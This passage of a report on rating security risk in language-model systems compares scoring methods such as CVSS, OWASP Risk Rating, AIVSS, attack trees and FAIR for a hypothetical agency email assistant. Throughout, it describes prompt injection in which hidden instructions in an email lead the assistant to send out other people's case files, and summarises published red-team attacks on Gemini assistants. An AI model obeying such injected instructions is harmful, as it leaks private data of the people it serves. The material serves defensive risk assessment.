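Changing the method can alter a rating as much as changing the assessor. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers about attacks on language models and defences against them, and scored 52 threats with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating. The latter is an older method from the security non-profit that wrote the incident response guide.

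The OWASP Risk Rating includes an explicit estimate of likelihood. The assessor scores eight factors from 0 to 9 and averages them. These factors include the attacker's skill and motive, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the weakness, and how likely the defender is to detect the attack. Technical impact is the average of four more factors: loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability (the ability to trace an action to a person). Each average is rated Low if it is below 3, Medium from 3 to just under 6, and High at 6 or above. A matrix then combines the likelihood and impact levels into an overall rating, which is Critical if both are High.

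By a count of the published labels, the two methods agree on 29 of the 52 threats. OWASP's label is higher for 17 and lower for 6. Moia and colleagues write that OWASP's rating was higher "in most cases", but that is true only of the threats on which the methods differ. OWASP rates six threats Critical and CVSS rates none. These are some of the differences:

| Threat | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP Risk Rating |
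|---|---|---|
| Stealing the keys that give access to a system | 5.8, Medium | Critical |
| Using a paid service at the victim's expense | 6.9, Medium | Critical |
| Extracting the prompts given to the model | 3.1, Low | High |
| Extracting memorised training data | 5.3, Medium | Low |
| A jailbreak written with another model's help | 7.6, High | Medium |

Some of the gap comes from motive, meaning the attacker's likely reward, which OWASP counts and CVSS doesn't. Moia and colleagues gave stolen keys the maximum motive score of 9. CVSS also lowers the score for an attack that is complex or needs a user's help, and they judged that stealing keys met both conditions.

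The accountability score also affects the overall rating. The four impact scores for stolen keys are 6, 3, 7 and 9, where the 9 is for accountability. They average 6.25, which is High. Without accountability, the average would be 5.3, which is Medium, and the overall rating would drop from Critical to High.

Averaging can seriously understate the severity of data leaks. Moia and colleagues scored the extraction of memorised data 9 out of 9 for lost confidentiality, but 0 for integrity, 0 for availability and 1 for accountability. The average is 2.5, so the technical impact is Low. A leak of every case file in the agency could also be rated Low if the assistant kept working and the agency could trace the attacker. The full method can also rate business impact, which should correct this, but Moia and colleagues omitted this rating because it varies between companies.

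The OWASP matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order, as Cox showed for risk matrices in general. Moia and colleagues multiplied likelihood by impact for each threat and found that one with a product of 33.1 was rated Medium, while another with a product of 24.4 was rated High.

Moia and colleagues used their own judgement to score one scenario per threat. They assumed that each system was vulnerable, so OWASP's "likelihood" is not the chance that an attack will happen. They offer the scores as references rather than exact measurements. In their later analysis of specific systems, they used only CVSS, which they found more objective.

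### AIVSS: raising the score for agents

OWASP has since designed a score for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its premise is that a flaw does more damage in a system that can plan, remember and use tools. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and the security company Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

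AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score. The assessor then scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives shortened versions of OWASP's descriptions, with illustrative scores for the email assistant with only its baseline controls.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only where little is at stake | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
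| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 0.5 |
| Language | Accepts only structured input | Uses ordinary language to look things up | Ordinary language drives its tools and plans | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation, strict limits | High variation, weak limits | 1 |
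| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Little way to trace its reasons | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers one session | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on different roles freely | 0 |
| Multiple agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or run new code | 0 |

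The factors add up to 6. OWASP then calculates an uplift, which fills part of the gap between the base score and 10:

*uplift* = (10 − *base*) × (*factor sum* ÷ 10) × *threat multiplier*

*score* = (*base* + *uplift*) × *mitigation factor*

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if there is no known way to exploit it. OWASP sets the default close to 1 because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so a published demonstration takes little work to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1 (the default) for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation, and 0.67 for strong mitigation, which has to be tested and reliably enforced.

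Suppose a prompt injection flaw in the assistant has a base score of 6.9, and the multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 1.8, which gives these scores:

| Mitigation | Calculation | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 8.704 × 1 | 8.7 | High |
| Partial | 8.704 × 0.83 | 7.2 | High |
| Strong | 8.704 × 0.67 | 5.8 | Medium |

### When the technical flaw hardly matters

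Let *w* be the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the AIVSS formula is then the same as

*score* = 10*w* + (1 − *w*) × *base*

This is a weighted average of 10 and the base score. The more agentic the system, the less weight the actual flaw gets. If every factor is 1 and the multiplier is 0.97,

*score* = 9.7 + 0.03 × *base*

For such an agent, a trivial flaw with a base score of 1 would score 9.7, and a critical flaw with a base score of 9 would score 10.0. Both results are rated Critical, so they would barely help the team decide which flaw to fix first.

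The effect is weaker for the email assistant but still large. Its *w* is 0.582, so a one-point difference in the base score changes the final score by only about 0.4. Any flaw with a base score from 2.8 to 7.4 would be rated High.

The final scores in OWASP's ten worked examples are also concentrated at the top of the scale. The base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, but seven of the final scores are Critical and three are High. In the most extreme case, the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 for an attack that gradually steers an assistant towards inaccurate answers.

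OWASP intends results like that one. It considers the agent's abilities the main source of risk in such cases and recommends limiting them rather than concentrating on the technical flaw. This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch fully removes, but poor advice for an ordinary bug, because a patch can remove the bug and leave no vulnerability to score.

An assessor can avoid some absurd results by counting only the factors that make a particular flaw worse. In OWASP's example of a tampered software library, the language factor is 0 because the attack doesn't involve ordinary language. But the examples don't apply the factors consistently. In one, criminals use an AI-generated identity to extort a chief executive, and the factors describe the criminals' agent instead of a system that someone is trying to protect.

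### When strong mitigation breaks the floor

The final score can fall below the CVSS base score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor", because the mitigation factor multiplies the base as well as the uplift. With strong mitigation, the email assistant scores 5.8, compared with a base of 6.9.

With strong mitigation, any flaw with a base score above 6.7 ends up below its supposed floor, because scores are capped at 10 before mitigation and therefore at 6.7 after it. Even a flaw scored 10 that criminals are already exploiting would be rated Medium if the assessor judged the mitigation strong. With partial mitigation, no flaw can be rated Critical.

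The word "floor" may describe only the step before mitigation. To keep the floor after mitigation, OWASP could apply the mitigation factor only to the uplift, which would give the assistant 8.1 with strong mitigation. But that formula would give no credit for a control that blocked the underlying flaw, so it isn't clearly better.

The choice of mitigation level therefore affects the score more than almost any other input. Suppose the agency makes staff approve every reply. If the assessor records this by lowering autonomy from 1 to 0, the score drops from 8.7 to 8.4. If the assessor records it as strong mitigation instead, the score drops to 5.8. Recording it both ways gives 5.6 but counts one control twice. The agency should decide in advance whether approval steps count under autonomy or mitigation, and require test results before it accepts a "strong" rating. Prompt injection defences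 would often fail that requirement, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the ones they tested.

The threat multiplier can also lower a system's score because nobody has tested it. If nobody has shown that an injection works against the assistant, an assessor could use 0.5 and get a score of 7.8. A careful test that found a working attack would raise the score to 8.7, even though the assistant hadn't changed. The default of 0.97 prevents this if assessors keep it when the assistant hasn't been tested.

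### OWASP's replies

OWASP answers some of these objections in the AIVSS document. It says the scores are ordinal, and tells assessors not to average them and to treat scores within a band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. On this view, the decimals in the trivial-flaw example don't matter. But the bands are still a problem, because the trivial flaw and the critical one fall in the same band.

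OWASP also says that a difference across a boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2, remains meaningful. This is hard to reconcile with its warning about decimals, since the same arithmetic produces both. The email assistant scores 7.2 with partial mitigation. If an assessor scored just three of the ten factors half a point lower, the score would be 6.9 and the flaw would move from High to Medium.

OWASP's strongest reply is that the mitigation value of 0.67 is provisional. It says the framework's designers agreed on the figure, and it plans to adjust the figure as organisations report how well their mitigations work. That is fair for version 0.8, but the equal weights of the ten factors need the same scrutiny, particularly since OWASP's own guide lists different factors as important for different risks.

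OWASP is also working on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for agents. SSVC uses a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action instead of a score. For the email assistant, the questions might be whether a stranger can reach the flaw, whether the assistant can send private data without approval, and whether anyone has shown that the attack works. If all three answers were yes, the agency could turn off automatic sending that day without first agreeing on an exact score.

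## Estimating the risk of a whole system

A severity score rates a single flaw. A leak of case files through the email assistant would take several steps, and some of them, such as opening a file or sending a reply, are things the assistant is supposed to do. To rate the risk of the leak, the agency has to combine the steps, then estimate how often someone will try and how much harm a successful attempt would do.

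### How an attack tree works

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. The attacker needs only one of the options at an OR branch, but all of them at an AND branch.

For the email assistant, the attacker's goal is to obtain other people's case files. One path is a prompt injection, which has four steps joined by AND, so all four must succeed. The probabilities are illustrative and apply to a single attempt.

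| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The email gets past the spam filter | 80% |
| The model follows the hidden instructions | 5% |
| The assistant can open other people's files | 100% |
| The reply goes out before anyone stops it | 50% |

The likelihood of the path is the product of its steps:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ = 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 2%

A second path, joined to the first by OR, is to steal a staff member's password. If that has a 1% chance of success and the two paths are independent, an attacker who tries both has a 2.98% chance of getting the files (1 − 0.98 × 0.99).

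The tree helps in choosing controls. Halving the chance of any one step halves the likelihood of the first path. Limiting the assistant to the case file for the email it is answering would cut the chance of the third step from 100% to almost zero, and the likelihood of the whole path would also fall to almost zero. This limit would not affect a thief with a password that gives direct access to the case files.

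The probability of success at each step has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, because the same advantages often help an attacker at several steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest pass each one 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 50% for each step, and multiplying these averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. The true chance is 41%, because most of the attackers who reach the second step are skilled.

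Few organisations have evidence for numbers like these, so published methods mostly use scores instead. Four recent ones each combine their scores differently.

### Averaging the difficulty of an attack

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants by hiding instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. They demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts, including stealing emails, deleting calendar events and opening the windows of a flat. They rated the risk to users with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars.

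In this method, impact is the highest of four ratings: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The last column of the table below gives these ratings and scores for a prompt injection against the email assistant.

| Factor | Scores 3 if the attack | Scores 0 if the attack | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
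| Equipment | Needs only a laptop or phone | Needs restricted tools such as commercial spyware | 3 |
| Expertise | Is within a layperson's ability | Needs a group of data scientists | 2 |
| Opportunity | Can happen at any time | Can happen about once a year | 3 |
| Knowledge | Needs only public information | Needs the assistant's implementation | 3 |
| Preparation | Takes less than a day | Takes months | 2 |
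| User interaction | Needs none | Needs a lot | 3 |

The average is 2.67, and any average of 2.4 or higher is rated Very likely. Because a leak of sensitive data also has a critical privacy impact, the risk is rated Critical, the highest rating in the matrix.

Averaging can overstate the likelihood of an attack, because one insurmountable obstacle barely lowers the score. An attack might need the assistant's private code, which no outsider has, but be as easy as possible in every other way. It would score 0 on one factor and 3 on the other five, and its average of 2.5 would still be rated Very likely. The factors also don't include how often the attack works, except that a harder target takes longer to prepare for.

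Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as High to Critical. They told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and by late June Google said it had deployed several layers of defences, including extra confirmation before sensitive actions. With mitigations, the researchers put the remaining risk at Very Low to Medium. This is a large drop, because for a threat with critical impact to reach Medium, its six scores have to total no more than 7 out of 18, unless the mitigations also reduce the impact.

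The demonstrations are strong evidence that the attacks worked on a real product. The ratings are much weaker evidence because they depend on the researchers' own scales and judgement. The 73% figure is a share of the threats they chose to analyse, so it does not estimate how many users will be attacked.

### Rating the easiest path

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models an assistant that answers medical questions using patients' records. It scores likelihood from 1 to 5 by the specialist knowledge and technical skill an attack needs, and impact from 1 to 5 by the harm to patients. When several paths lead to the same harm, it uses the likelihood score of the most plausible one.

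They published detailed ratings for one attacker goal, interfering with medical procedures:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection is the most plausible path to the first two. It is part of the third too, but the attacker usually also has to exploit weaknesses in the software that assigns tasks, so the third is less likely.

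Rating a system by its easiest attack path makes sense because attackers can choose their path, but it ignores how many paths there are. A system with one path that has a 10% chance of success gets the same rating as a system with five such paths, even though an attacker who could try all five would have a 41% chance of success if the attempts were independent. And when the owner blocks the easiest path, the next easiest sets the rating. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that if the owner hardened the model against injection, less likely paths could become the main ones. They haven't yet checked their ratings with doctors or security practitioners, which they list as future work.

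In a second, more numerical paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) give each step in the tree the exploitability part of a CVSS 3.1 score, usually borrowed from a known software flaw that resembles the step. An OR branch takes the highest score among its options, and an AND branch takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. They add impact once, at the top of the tree.

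In the prompt injection path, the attacker must first gain control of the model's input, for example by hijacking a user's account or computer, and then get the model to follow the injected instructions. Both stages score 3.89, the maximum, so the path also scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for a serious loss of integrity and rounding up gives 7.5, which is High.

"Low" in this path's row of the results table refers to attack complexity, one of the inputs to the score, not the level of risk. Low complexity means the attack is easy, which raises the score. The 7.5 is calculated with the CVSS formula, so there is no conflict with CVSS.

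A bigger problem is that 13 of the 15 main branches in the three trees score exactly 7.5. The researchers explain that most of the paths are open to anyone on the network and that they gave every goal one serious kind of impact, so the formula keeps producing the same number. They suggest using the scores mainly to compare defences:

| Controls added to the prompt injection path | Score |
|---|---|
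| None | 7.5 |
| Protection against hijacked computers | 6.5 |
| Guardrails on what the model accepts | 5.9 |
| Protection for every way of reaching the model | 5.3 |
| The same protection, plus human approval of important actions | 5.3 |

Human approval adds nothing to the score in the last row because the other stage is already harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a practical advantage that helps an organisation avoid paying twice, although they accept that approval may be worthwhile for safety. I would be wary of cutting a control on this basis.

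If two independent controls each stop 90% of attacks, one alone lets through 10% and both together let through 1%. A rule based on the lowest score would give both cases the same rating.

The tree also needs changes before it fits the email assistant. A stranger can reach the assistant's model without hijacking anything, because the model reads every email that arrives. Stronger logins and better-protected computers, which account for most of the improvement in the table, wouldn't block this path. The scores are estimates by analogy, and the researchers didn't test them by attacking a running system.

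### Checking a score against a test

In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a small system. Their method adapts STRIDE, an older checklist of six kinds of software threat, and multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Scores of 20 or more are Critical, 12 to 19 High, 6 to 11 Medium, and 5 or less Low.

The testers tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model, in an isolated test environment. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. Before any mitigation, 80% of the attacks succeeded, and the testers rated the risk Critical, with a score of 20 (likelihood 4 × consequence 5). They then removed formatting from retrieved documents and marked the emails as outside text. The success rate fell to 15%, and they lowered the rating to Medium, with a score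 of 10 (likelihood 2 × consequence 5).

The success rate fell by a factor of more than five, but the score only halved. It isn't obvious that the likelihood should have changed at all, because the scale defines likelihood by the tools and expertise an attack needs, and the mitigations were not tested against attackers who adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues broke most defences of this kind by adapting their attacks. The published rates of 75% and 85% can't be exact, because each of the five categories had 30 trials and neither rate corresponds to a whole number of successes.

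Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they relied on one case study and that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. They plan a study with several assessors.

### One leak under four methods

The table below gives each method's rating for the same leak of case files. For the two methods that multiply scores, staff approval is assumed to lower the likelihood by one level. The medical impact scale doesn't fit a public agency well, so the leak is counted as moderate harm to many people, which scores 4.

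| Method | Baseline controls | Staff approve every reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues | Critical | Critical |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi, likelihood × impact | 16 | 12 |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | 20, Critical | 15, High |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi, CVSS-based tree | 7.5, High | 6.5, Medium |

All four methods rate the leak as serious when only the baseline controls are in place. They differ in how much approval reduces that rating, mainly because they combine their inputs differently. In the first method, approval lowers one of six scores from 3 to 2, and the average remains above 2.4. In the last, approval changes one of the four numbers that the formula multiplies, which moves the leak into a lower band.

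An agency that uses one of these methods should therefore keep using it, and shouldn't compare its ratings with those of an organisation that uses another. None of the methods counts how many attacks occur, so their ratings can't be converted into a number of leaks per year.

### Expert votes against recorded incidents

Incident records seem like a natural source for estimating how often attacks and failures happen. OWASP used them for the first time in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list of the main security risks in software built on language models. In its announcement, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says hundreds of experts contributed, and the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says the project tested their expertise against thousands of real incidents.

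The announcement doesn't give the weights. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the experts' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, so about 14% were excluded.

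The vote and the incident records differed most on prompt injection. It came first, as it has in every edition, but CyberSaint says the incident data alone would have pushed it out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* also notes how few incidents there were. The vote and the records matched much more closely on excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more permissions or independence than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third.

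The way a method converts votes and incidents into scores can affect the ranking as much as the 75% and 25% weights do. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the data would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and a risk that came third in both would have ranked above it with a score of 3.

According to CyberSaint, OWASP attributes the gap to years of work on defences, which have reduced the number of successful injections even though the opportunity to attack is as large as ever. This is plausible, but the incident counts would also fit at least two other explanations. Successful injections may be common but rarely recorded, or the experts may be overestimating the risk.

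Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's compilers as saying that they learned more from the disagreements than from the agreements. That seems a fair way to use the data. The agency can use a risk's position on the list to decide what to examine first, but can infer almost nothing from it about how likely the risk is in its own system.

### What incident records leave out

An incident gets into a public database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, makes it public, and describes it well enough for others to classify it. A prompt injection can easily go unnoticed, because the assistant sends an ordinary email from its own account and nothing stops working.

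If victims notice one leak in ten and publish one in five of those, the database contains 2% of all leaks, so 20 records represent about 1,000 leaks. If a new law then made victims publish every leak they noticed, the count would rise from 20 to 100 without any change in the risk.

Vulnerability databases have a different problem, which is that they count flaws rather than attacks. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, has one entry in the public catalogue, and there is no evidence that it was used maliciously. A flaw that criminals had used against a thousand companies would also have one entry.

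Even a complete count wouldn't be a rate. To get a rate, an analyst has to divide by exposure, meaning the number of systems that could have had the incident and how long they were in use:

*rate* = *incidents* ÷ (*systems* × *years*)

Suppose a database lists 40 leaks in a year from email assistants and 10 from assistants that handle medical records. If 100,000 organisations use email assistants and 1,000 use medical-records assistants, the yearly leak rates per organisation are 0.04% and 1%. The rate for medical-records assistants is 25 times as high, even though the database lists fewer leaks from them.

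Trends can mislead in the same way. If leaks triple in a year while the number of assistants quadruples, each assistant has become a quarter less likely to leak. Nobody publishes a reliable count of how many generative AI systems in use have access to private files, so analysts usually can't make this correction.

Using a different database can reverse the result. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) based its likelihood scores on how often each problem appeared in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Prompt injection got the maximum score of 5, but OWASP's records would have left it out of the top ten a year later. Defences may have improved during that year, but the two projects also used different sources and categories.

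### From attempts to money

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a method for expressing security risk as money lost per year. It divides the question into parts that an organisation can estimate separately:

*annual loss* = *attempts per year* × *share that succeed* × *average loss*

The first two parts together give the number of losses per year. The third includes direct costs, such as staff time and repairs, and costs from other people's reactions, such as fines and lawsuits. A full analysis uses a range for each part instead of a single number.

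Suppose the agency's assistant faces 200 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, as in the attack tree, and the average loss is $5,000:

200 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $20,000 a year

The agency can compare this figure with the price of a control, which it can't do with a rating from a matrix. A filter that halved the success rate would save $10,000 a year, so it would be worth buying at $3,000 a year but not at $30,000.

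The expected loss is only as reliable as the estimated number of attempts. If the agency faced two campaigns a year instead, each with the same 2% chance of success, the expected loss would be $200. A public body also has to decide whose losses to count. If it counts only its own, it may assign a low loss to a leak that ruins an applicant's life.

An average loss of $5,000 can also describe very different situations. The table below assumes four successful attacks a year. In the second row, 99% of them expose one file and cost $1,000, while 1% expose many files and cost $401,000. In the third row, an attack that exposes many files costs $5 million.

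| Losses from successful attacks | Average loss | Expected loss per year | Loss in a year without a large leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 99% cost $1,000, 1% cost $401,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 99% cost $1,000, 1% cost $5 million | $50,990 | About $204,000 | $4,000 |

The first two rows have the same expected loss, but an agency in the second row would lose about $4,000 in most years and over $400,000 in roughly one year in 25. It would need reserves or insurance that one in the first wouldn't.

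The agency's own records would probably not show the difference between the last two rows. Over five years it would have about 20 successful attacks, and there is an 82% chance that none of them would cause a large leak. If none did, the agency would estimate its average loss at $1,000 and its annual loss at $4,000, which is a fifth of the true annual figure in the second row and about 2% of that in the third.

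Rare large losses also change which control is worth most. Halving the success rate would save $10,000 a year in the second row and $102,000 in the third. Limiting the assistant to one file at a time, so that every leak cost $1,000, would save $16,000 and $200,000 in those rows. The limit is therefore the better choice whichever row is right, unless it costs much more.

### How a simulation can look too certain

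When the inputs are uncertain, analysts often use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how much the result varies. The method is sound, but the spread of the results depends on the ranges the analyst chose.

CORTEX is a good example. It gives 29 kinds of AI vulnerability a score from 0 to 1. Likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*), each on a scale up to 5, go into a formula that is equivalent to

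*U* = 1 − *e*^(−3*LI*/25)

In CORTEX, 35% of the final score comes from *U*, which is based on likelihood and impact. The other 65% comes from five ratings of the system and its surroundings, such as how sensitive its use is and how well its owner controls it. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, which gives a *U* of 0.909. With the other five ratings included, its final score is 0.756, which CORTEX rates High.

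Muhammad and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations, varying likelihood and impact by 10% in either direction and the other ratings slightly around their usual values. The median score for prompt injection was 0.7548, and 90% of the scores were at or below 0.7706. They concluded that the risk stays firmly in the High band.

The range is narrow mostly because of the choice of 10%. Nobody measured the likelihood of prompt injection to within 10%, and OWASP's incident data would suggest a much lower value than 5. If the likelihood were 1 and everything else the same, the score would be about 0.571, which is Moderate. The difference between 0.571 and 0.756 is nearly 12 times the gap between the median and the 90% mark. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would make the published figures more precise but no more accurate.

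The five shared ratings also limit how much the scores can vary. In this example they add 0.4375 to every vulnerability's score, so a vulnerability with no recorded incidents scores 0.438 and the worst possible one scores 0.770. No vulnerability in the system could be rated Minimal or Critical, whatever the evidence.

The agency could make the same mistake with its $20,000 estimate. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by only 10%, the annual loss would be between about $14,600 and $26,600, a range that looks precise enough to put in a budget.

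Each input could be ten times too high or too low. Suppose the agency is 90% sure that each one is within that range, the errors are independent, and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the annual loss is then about $370 to $1.1 million. The median is still $20,000, but the mean is almost $380,000 because possible losses extend much further above the median than below it. This range is too wide to base a budget on, so the agency's next step should be to test the assistant to narrow the estimated success rate, and improve its logs to narrow the estimated number of attempts.

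### How quickly a likelihood estimate ages

Each of these estimates applies to a system as it was when it was assessed. After about four months of work by Google, the ratings of Gemini's assistants fell from mostly High or Critical to Medium or lower, and the 73% figure was out of date.

Likelihood can rise just as suddenly. In STRIDE-AI, an attack that needs a lot of resources and has no public tools scores 1, while an attack with automated tools that almost anyone can use scores 5. If someone publishes such a tool, the score can jump from 1 to 5 in a day without any change to the target. AI systems that help with hacking could have a similar effect on the expertise score used by Nassi and colleagues, because a capable one may let a layperson do what used to take a specialist.

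Gradual change matters too, especially over a period as long as the agency's three years. The earlier estimate of an 11% chance of a successful injection over that time assumed that there would always be two campaigns a year, each with a 2% chance of success. The table shows how the estimate differs if the number of campaigns or their success rate changes steadily from that starting point.

| Change over the three years | Chance of a successful injection | Australian likelihood level |
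|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Unlikely |
| Campaigns double every year | 33% | Possible |
| Success rate halves every year | 4.9% | Rare |
| Both | 11% | Unlikely |

The rates of change are invented, but neither is extreme for a technology whose models and attack tools change several times a year. If every successful injection led to the leak, the second row would raise the agency's data security rating from Medium to High. The two assessors who disagreed about the leak could both have been right about the present but expected different changes over the next three years.

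The agency should therefore record the date of each likelihood estimate and the trend it assumes. An EPSS score covers only the next 30 days. A three-year estimate needs regular review, and the agency should make a new one immediately if the provider changes the model, someone publishes an attack that works on it, the agency gives the assistant a new tool, or the logs show a clear increase in attempts.
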